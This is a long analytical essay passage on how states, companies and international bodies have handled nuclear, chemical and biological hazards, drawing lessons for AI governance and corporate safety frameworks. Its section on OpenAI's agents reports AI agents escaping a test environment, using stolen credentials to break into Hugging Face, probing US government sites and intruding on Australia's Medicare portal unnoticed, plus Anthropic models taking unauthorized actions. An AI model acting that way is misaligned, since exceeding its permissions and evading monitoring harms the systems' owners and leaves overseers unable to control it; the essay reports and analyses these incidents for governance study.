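In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified American archives to test two explanations of why none of this had ended in catastrophe. High-reliability theorists had studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and concluded that good organisations can run hazardous technology with very few accidents. Their advice, listed in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019), includes installing backups, letting the people closest to a problem act on it, training constantly and learning from near misses. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable. In his view, small failures in a complex system combine in ways operators can't follow. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one step leads to the next without any slack, the failures spread before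 anyone can intervene.

Sagan found that American nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's account better, and the bomber at Thule shows why. The Air Force kept a B-52 over the base as a backup, so that if the early-warning radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked it. But the plane carried four hydrogen bombs, and an accidental explosion above the radar would have looked much like a Soviet attack.

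Safety also competed with other aims. Borrie describes how in the 1970s the US Air Force resisted fitting extra safety devices to its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. The United States kept ageing Titan II missiles in service partly as bargaining chips for arms talks. In 1980 a repairman in Arkansas dropped a wrench socket that punctured one of these missiles. The missile later exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21, but its warhead did not go off.

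A defender of the high-reliability view could answer that the safeguards worked in these cases, including the switch at Goldsboro and Petrov himself. Sagan's near misses show that catastrophe was close only if the remaining barriers were weak, which he could not test by rerunning history. At Goldsboro, though, the last barrier was a kind of switch that had already operated by accident elsewhere. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that the high-reliability findings apply to complex, high-risk systems. Carrier crews can learn from landing aircraft every day, but nobody gets regular practice at nuclear war.

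Custody of US nuclear weapons improved. *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a Defense Nuclear Agency report by Reese from the 1980s, describes how newer warheads combine "strong links", switches that close only on a unique signal from the operator, with "weak links", vital parts that fail first in a fire or crash and leave the weapon inoperable. Two people had to agree before arming or releasing a weapon, and a new lock on bomb racks was designed to stay locked if it failed. The military also fitted many weapons with coded locks and ended the armed flights that had caused the worst accidents.

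A division of roles inside the state deserves part of the credit. The Energy Department owned the warheads and was responsible for their design, while the armed forces held them. Sandia's engineers therefore understood the weapons without being responsible for keeping them ready for war, and they pressed for safety changes that the Air Force resisted. A government that put its AI developers, users and safety engineers under one commander would lose that advantage.

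### What 81 clean years prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no accident has caused a nuclear explosion. If the chance of such an event is *p* each year, independently of other years, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)^81, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3.6%. So we can say with 95% confidence that the average annual risk has been below about 3.6%.

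That ceiling is not very reassuring, because a risk of 3.7% a year would mean a 61% chance of an event in the next 25 years. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would have been a 44% chance of a clean record so far, and an event would be more likely than not within 70 years. The record is also consistent with almost no risk, since the rule gives only a ceiling. Counting weapon-years instead of years doesn't lower the ceiling. An arsenal of 10,000 weapons over 81 years would give 810,000 weapon-years and a ceiling of 3.7 in a million per weapon per year, which is still 3.7% a year for the whole arsenal.

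After the accidents of the 1960s, American safety officials set a much stricter target. The annual risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was to be no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. Confirming this by experience would have taken three million years without an accidental detonation, so they had to rely on engineering analysis. The National Security Archive's documents show that in the mid-1970s Sandia's experts could not work out how unsafe a weapon would be in some kinds of accident. Because no accidental detonation had happened, senior officials decided they could do more studies and make improvements gradually. But they could not have told from about 30 years without one whether the annual risk was one in a million or one in a hundred.

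Near misses are more informative, but not conclusive. If each of the 13 cases on the Chatham House list had a one in ten chance of ending in nuclear use, there would still have been about a one in four chance that none of them did.

The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, no historians would be left to record it, so the record would show no such war however likely one was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper, and philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. The effect matters less for smaller events. Historians would have survived a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro, so the absence of accidental nuclear explosions is better evidence of safety than the absence of all-out nuclear war. Sagan wanted those who think states can manage nuclear weapons safely forever to prove it,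 instead of citing "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

### Kyshtym, Sverdlovsk and experiments on people

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals after its cooling failed. Fallout reached an area where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 of them, many after months of exposure, without explaining why. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev revealed the disaster in 1976, and the Soviet government admitted it in 1989. The CIA had known about an accident there for years and had also kept it secret.

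American officials also kept some secrets to avoid embarrassment rather than to keep a weapon from an enemy. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, in nearly every case without their informed consent. In a 1947 memo, the commission told staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified some of the patients in 1993. President Clinton then set up an advisory committee, which found that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, though many used only tiny doses.

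In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and KGB officers removed hospital records, but two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. In 1980 the United States accused the Soviets of a leak, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the meat story plausible for years. Boris Yeltsin, the local party chief in 1979, admitted as Russia's president in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson's team then mapped where the victims had been and reported in *Science* (1994) that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

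The laboratory was part of a much larger programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed them. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its directors, defected to Britain in 1989. The convention had no inspectors who might have found it sooner.

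States have sometimes used their chemical weapons. Iraq used them against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, and Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in 2013. In Britain, a young airman called Ronald Maddison died in 1953 after government scientists put sarin on his arm. A secret inquest ruled his death misadventure, but a second inquest in 2004 found that the state had killed him unlawfully. States can also give up such weapons, as the United States did when it finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in July 2023.

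Recent laboratory mistakes have become public faster. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, announced that staff had sent anthrax to less secure laboratories, wrongly believing it was dead. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though nobody fell ill. The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been making a similar mistake for over a decade. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew anthrax from a supposedly dead sample, and investigators traced live shipments to nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad. Dugway had tested its samples, but the tests missed the surviving spores.

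### From warheads to models

Much of what made nuclear custody workable does not apply to AI. An inventory can reveal that a warhead is missing, and even at Minot somebody eventually noticed which missiles had gone. It would not reveal that a spy had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. Built-in safeguards are also easier to remove from AI. The strong links inside a warhead are hard to bypass, but someone who has a model's weights can often train away its refusals.

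AI's civilian uses make it harder to lock up. A warhead can deter an enemy from inside a silo, but a model is useful only when people run it, so a state that kept AI in a bunker would lose most of the benefit. Pathogens are a closer comparison, because they can reproduce and researchers need them for vaccines and tests. Dugway sent anthrax to outside laboratories for legitimate reasons, and relied on a safety check that did not work. Whoever holds AI will also have to give many people access to it, and will rely on tests that may miss the dangers they are meant to detect.

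A record without catastrophe would be even weaker evidence of safety for AI than for bombs. Chatbots have been in wide public use since late 2022. Under the exact version of the earlier calculation, four years without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks above 53%. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, although the systems become more capable every few months.

The behaviour of the organisations carries over better to AI, because the Air Force's reasons for delaying safety work had little to do with physics. It wanted money for new weapons, and it could keep its near misses from people who might have objected. An AI project under pressure to beat China would have both problems and much less time. Sandia's experts identified four types of weapon as urgent safety concerns in the mid-1970s, and the Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but all four were still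 a concern in Sandia's own safety history in 1987. An AI developer would release many new models before a government working at that speed had fixed the faults in the first.

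## How private firms have handled hazardous technology and their own AI safety promises

Companies have also run dangerous technology for generations, and one of their accidents killed more people than any known accident with a state's nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Their record is somewhat easier to study than an army's because courts can make a company hand over its files, though cases often settle before that happens.

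### Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticide, at a plant in Bhopal in central India. The tank overheated and a poisonous cloud spread over nearby neighbourhoods. The plant belonged to an Indian company in which Union Carbide, an American firm, held just over half the shares. Managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration months earlier. The tower for burning off escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber for neutralising it could not handle a leak that large. Indian investigators blamed careless pipe-washing for letting the water in. Union Carbide has always maintained that a disgruntled worker did it, though sabotage would not explain the state of the safeguards.

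India's official death toll eventually reached 5,295, though some estimates exceed 15,000, and the government counted more than 550,000 injured. The government sued for about $3 billion, but an American judge sent the case to India's courts. In 1989 Union Carbide settled for $470 million, or about $830 for each person on the official lists, and its share price rose that day. Shavell's judgment-proof firm escapes part of the cost of the harm it causes because it cannot pay. Union Carbide had billions in assets and could have paid more, but nobody made it do so.

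After inflation, BP paid roughly 70 times as much for the Deepwater Horizon disaster as Union Carbide paid for Bhopal. BP was a richer company, and it faced the US government over damage to the US coast. On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the rig, killing 11 workers and starting a leak that lasted 87 days. BP later put its total bill at about $65 billion, including a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five states. Transocean, which owned the rig, paid $1.4 billion in federal penalties, and Halliburton, which cemented the well, paid about $1.1 billion to settle private claims.

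Even a very large bill for an accident deters only managers who think one could happen to them. Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, the well was weeks behind schedule and tens of millions of dollars over budget, and the crew explained away a pressure test that should have stopped work. The Minerals Management Service was responsible for both inspecting offshore safety and collecting the government's income from offshore oil. After the spill, the Interior Department split up the agency to end this conflict of interest. A government that took shares in AI companies while regulating them would recreate it.

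### Why nuclear operators inspected one another

American nuclear utilities have the best claim to have policed themselves. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new plants for about a year. Before the end of 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

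The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams, including engineers from other utilities, to each plant about every two years to grade it from 1 to 5. The grades are never made public, but for years INPO's president read them out to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility had to face peers who knew about its problems. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, though new federal rules and better equipment also contributed.

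Joseph Rees named his history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because each utility knew that another accident anywhere could close the whole industry. The Price-Anderson Act also links the utilities financially. If damages from one accident exceed the plant's own insurance, every reactor's operator must contribute, now up to a little over $160 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion across the industry. The utilities also had little to lose by helping each other, since most were local monopolies with prices set by state officials.

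Peer pressure did not always work. INPO complained for years about inattentive operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the plant's owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. Inspectors also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid to a thin steel lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

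The oil industry shows how the model can weaken when copied. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon recommended a similar body for offshore drilling and warned against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group, but the industry put it there anyway.

Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July about a similar body, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Sam Altman, he writes, told OpenAI's staff that the laboratories would have to create it without the government. An accident at one laboratory could bring regulation down on all of them, so each depends to some extent on the others' safety. But they compete for the same customers and engineers, none of them pays for another's accident, and no regulator can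 yet close one of them for ignoring its peers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a nuclear plant. Congress could make every frontier developer liable for a share of the cost of any other's catastrophe, which would give each a reason to inspect the rest.

### Safety frameworks and their escape clauses

For now the companies' main promises are in their safety frameworks, published statements of which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do on finding them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and in February 2026 it rewrote it:

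| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3, since February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it lacked the required safeguards | Drops the promise, though Anthropic remains free to pause | Weaker |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at a future capability level | Recommended for the whole industry | Weaker |
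| AI that automates AI research | Required a written case that the risks were acceptable, once a model could replace a junior researcher | Sets a higher threshold, then commits Anthropic to pursue its own non-binding goals | Weaker |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do | Kept |
| Reports on risk | Mostly about individual models | Every three to six months, covering overall risk and some unreleased models | Stronger |
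| Outside review | Annual check on procedures | Adds review of some risk reports, which an independent trust can also request | Stronger |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its policy. The first was that if it slowed down while rivals didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave it a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic was candid about this second problem, which applies to any framework in which a company evaluates its own models.

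Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if any rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund think many readers took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They disliked the rewrite at first, then decided that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

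OpenAI also loosened its commitments. Under the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, it would release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly, judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. The new version also dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, although both have extended their frameworks to cover more kinds of danger.

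With clauses like these, one reckless company can release all the others from their promises, even if it never made a promise itself. Conditional promises can still be useful if rivals can check on each other, because each then knows that if it cheats, the others will stop holding back. But these companies mostly learn about each other's safeguards from press releases. Anthropic's version now also commits the company to making a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it can do so at similar cost.

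Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy has already made a difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models. According to a document published a day earlier, its newest model had probably not crossed the threshold. The 2025 policy required a written case for safety at a lower threshold than this, but the current policy does not require one at all, though the risk reports may cover some of the same ground.

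Smaller rules have also been loosened to match practice. In its review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be right, but a regulated company would have had to persuade its regulator to allow the change.

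### Two scorecards

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an outside attempt to measure how well the 16 signatories kept eight commitments that the Biden administration had sought from 2023. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave a point only where the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 supplied evidence.

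The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three questions, and 11 of them scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company with excellent security might reasonably say little about it, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but their main complaint is that nobody set up a way to monitor the promises, so two years later the public could not tell whether the promises had changed how companies behaved. The 2026 White House accord improves on this a little, because its signatories promised to hire outside auditors. But that promise is also voluntary, and the auditors will report to the companies' own directors.

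The most recent independent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, the institute's term for plans to keep control of very advanced AI. The panel also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisers, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

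Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its worries. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their weights and leave safety controls to customers. Each grade is an average of personal judgements against a demanding standard, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades. The evidence stops at June 3, just before the year's worst known incidents.

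### OpenAI's agents and its dismissed researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published a detailed report in late August.

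On September 25 OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on two websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and had accessed Census Bureau data. OpenAI said the information was public and that it had found no sign of access to accounts or damage to the SEC's systems (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce, an independent research laboratory, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a crude, unsuccessful hack on an Education Department website.

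OpenAI and Transluce differ over who noticed the agents' activities. OpenAI attributes its disclosure to its continuing review of its models' behaviour. Transluce says it found new details of the agents' activities on the open web and took them to OpenAI. Görgen writes that OpenAI missed the intrusions until Transluce found them. Both may have contributed, since Transluce's details concerned some activity that had already come to light. The agents acted without the company's knowledge, as The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). Altman conceded that disclosure had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

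An Australian case supports that admission. Görgen reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, and that the company learned of it in August and told the government on September 10 through a public mailbox. He also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned managers, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that nobody was monitoring the new models properly during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to keep to the release schedule, the same kind of pressure BP's crew had worked under.

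Anthropic also had incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), they involved models running without their usual cyber safeguards for a test, and in one case an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment gave the model internet access.

On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable,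 believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Either account could be true, since OpenAI has not published its evidence. A laboratory that guards dangerous secrets has to be able to dismiss people who leak them. But the dismissals could do harm even if they were justified, because other employees cannot tell which conversations with an outside evaluator might get them fired. OpenAI could reduce that harm by letting an independent reviewer see the evidence and publish a verdict.

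### What firms have done without a legal order

However, AI companies have taken costly precautions that no law required. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. The Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 off the market within days and did not lift the order until July 1. The government evidently tolerated less risk than Anthropic did, but Anthropic had judged Mythos dangerous and restricted it before any official told it to.

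AI companies also publish a good deal of evidence of their own faults, more than any weapons laboratory made public during the Cold War. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on its own limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Less reassuringly, the outside scrutiny of its main safety argument includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. In October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a voluntary goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result.

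AI firms are also giving outsiders more access. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access like an employee's, and the Future of Life Institute's panel praised OpenAI's external testing. Fortune (2026) reported that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes and pause a model automatically if they cannot resolve the problem in that time. Görgen writes that OpenAI admitted to another intrusion on September 20, weeks after announcing new safeguards.

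In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one careful company can raise the standards of the rest. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, but the history of safety frameworks gives it some support. Williams and Freund note that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies can also copy each other's retreats, as the fate of the pledges to pause suggests, so the laws may last longer than the voluntary practices.

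The same essay describes the most substantial voluntary step so far. In June Anthropic had declined to pause alone, arguing that this would only change who was in the lead (Quartz, 2026). By the end of November it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

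According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Its shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the argument against pausing alone would lead one to expect a fall. Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is first trying a 14-day wait itself.

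## How the IAEA, the WHO and other international technical bodies have performed

Unlike governments and companies, international bodies have almost no record of holding dangerous things, because governments have asked them to inspect, advise or coordinate and have never let one hold a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has come closest. Since 2019 it has owned 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere, though the uranium would need much more enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. Their history is therefore good evidence about how an AI inspectorate might perform, but weak evidence about a joint AI project.

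### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the checks by which the IAEA verifies that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires them of every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* describes the procedure, which has five main steps:

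1. The country declares all its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, then reports every import, export and change.
2. Inspectors compare what each facility should contain with what they measure. Their unit is the "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They aim to notice missing bomb-ready material within a month.
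3. Inspectors visit to weigh and sample the material. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched it.
4. The agency's staff decide whether the declaration is correct and complete. The director general reports any violation to the Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries.
5. The board can find a country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

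Measuring nuclear material is not precise enough on its own for IAEA inspectors to be sure that none is missing. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could go missing within the margin of error, so they also need seals and cameras. The agency has little money for this work. In 2020 it had about 270 inspectors for more than 180 countries and spent about €148 million on verification, while New York City's police department costs more than $5 billion a year.

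### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre twice a year but saw only the facilities Iraq had declared, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. After Iraq lost the war, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go wherever they needed to. Thorne, who led one of the missions, describes what followed in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). The first team noticed that a supposed transformer factory had a far larger power supply than it needed. Governments' reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left.

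Iraqi soldiers kept the second inspection team out of a military camp for three days, and by then the discs had gone. The next time, the inspectors arrived at a camp unannounced. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles carrying uranium enrichment equipment out of a back gate. Iraq soon admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium.

The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme for years, then uncovered it in a few months once it had wider access and other countries' intelligence. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol to make some of that access routine. A country that accepts the protocol declares more, including nuclear research and every building on a nuclear site, and lets inspectors look for activities it has not declared. Acceptance is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

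Inspectors have also been right when powerful governments were wrong. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that three months of renewed inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded two weeks later, and its own investigators eventually confirmed this finding.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but let no inspectors in under it until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The inspectors' samples of the plutonium did not match their samples of the waste from making it, and in April 1993 the IAEA (1993) told the Security Council that North Korea had probably separated plutonium several times.

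The best clue was the missing waste, because a kilogram of plutonium is easy to hide but separating it leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of the kind used to store it, one of which North Korea had disguised with earth and newly planted trees. The IAEA asked for a special inspection, which it had never before demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

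This was good detective work, but it did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze the known plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring for eight years. When the deal collapsed in December 2002, North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. The Security Council's response was mild. It expressed "concern" the following April, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 and left again in April 2009, after North Korea ended all cooperation.

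### Iran to the end of 2026

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and Russia and China voted with the Western powers to impose sanctions. A 2015 agreement lifted those sanctions in return for limits on enrichment and much closer monitoring. The limits and monitoring lasted until some time after the United States left the agreement in 2018.

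On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to justify the attack. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

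Nobody outside Iran can say what happened to its stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. About 265 kg of that is uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China against. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) explains that sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

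Iran's ambassador said that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access for inspectors "materially impossible", and its president offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic settlement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Western powers replied in November that the IAEA saw no technical obstacle. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reported that in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

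The IAEA's board has reported six countries to the Security Council over secret nuclear work: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The agency's own measurements first exposed only North Korea. War, defectors, foreign intelligence or the government's own decision to disclose the work exposed the other five. That count leaves out any country that never started a secret programme because it expected to get caught. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975, and there are still fewer than ten. Alliances and cost also help explain this, and no one can say how much safeguards contributed.

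### The WHO and governments that don't want bad news

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates countries' responses to disease but cannot enter a country without its permission. Its handling of SARS, a new and often fatal lung infection, shows how much it could do despite this limit. China had concealed the scale of its outbreak. In March 2003 the WHO issued a global alert and set up a network of laboratories that identified the virus within about a month. It also advised travellers to avoid affected places, though it had no clear legal authority to do so. Its director general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China. The outbreak ended that July after about 8,000 cases and 774 deaths.

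Governments then rewrote the International Health Regulations, which since 2007 have let the WHO act on unofficial reports and declare an international emergency, its strongest warning. The WHO was slow to declare one for Ebola. Guinea confirmed the disease in March 2014, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June that the epidemic was out of control, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8. Emails that the Associated Press obtained show that officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried about angering the affected countries. More than 11,000 people died, though nobody knows how many an earlier declaration would have saved.

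The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, reviewed the handling of COVID-19 in 2021. It concluded that the WHO could have declared an emergency on January 22, 2020, eight days before it did. It criticized governments more harshly, most of which waited through February to see what would happen. The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish what it knew without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice with a guaranteed right of access. It also wanted members' fees to cover two-thirds of the core budget. Fees then covered less than a fifth of the total budget, and donors decided how most of the rest was spent.

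Governments have not granted that right of access. The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement on May 20, 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly hand over samples of dangerous germs, and manufacturers would set aside some of the resulting vaccines for the WHO to distribute. Negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover and how to govern the system. The United States, once the WHO's largest funder, left the organization in January 2026.

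### Chemical weapons, germs and smallpox

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the best record of any inspectorate. Its inspectors watched eight countries destroy all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, finishing in July 2023. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts no member from inspection, so international inspectors worked at American and Russian weapons plants for years.

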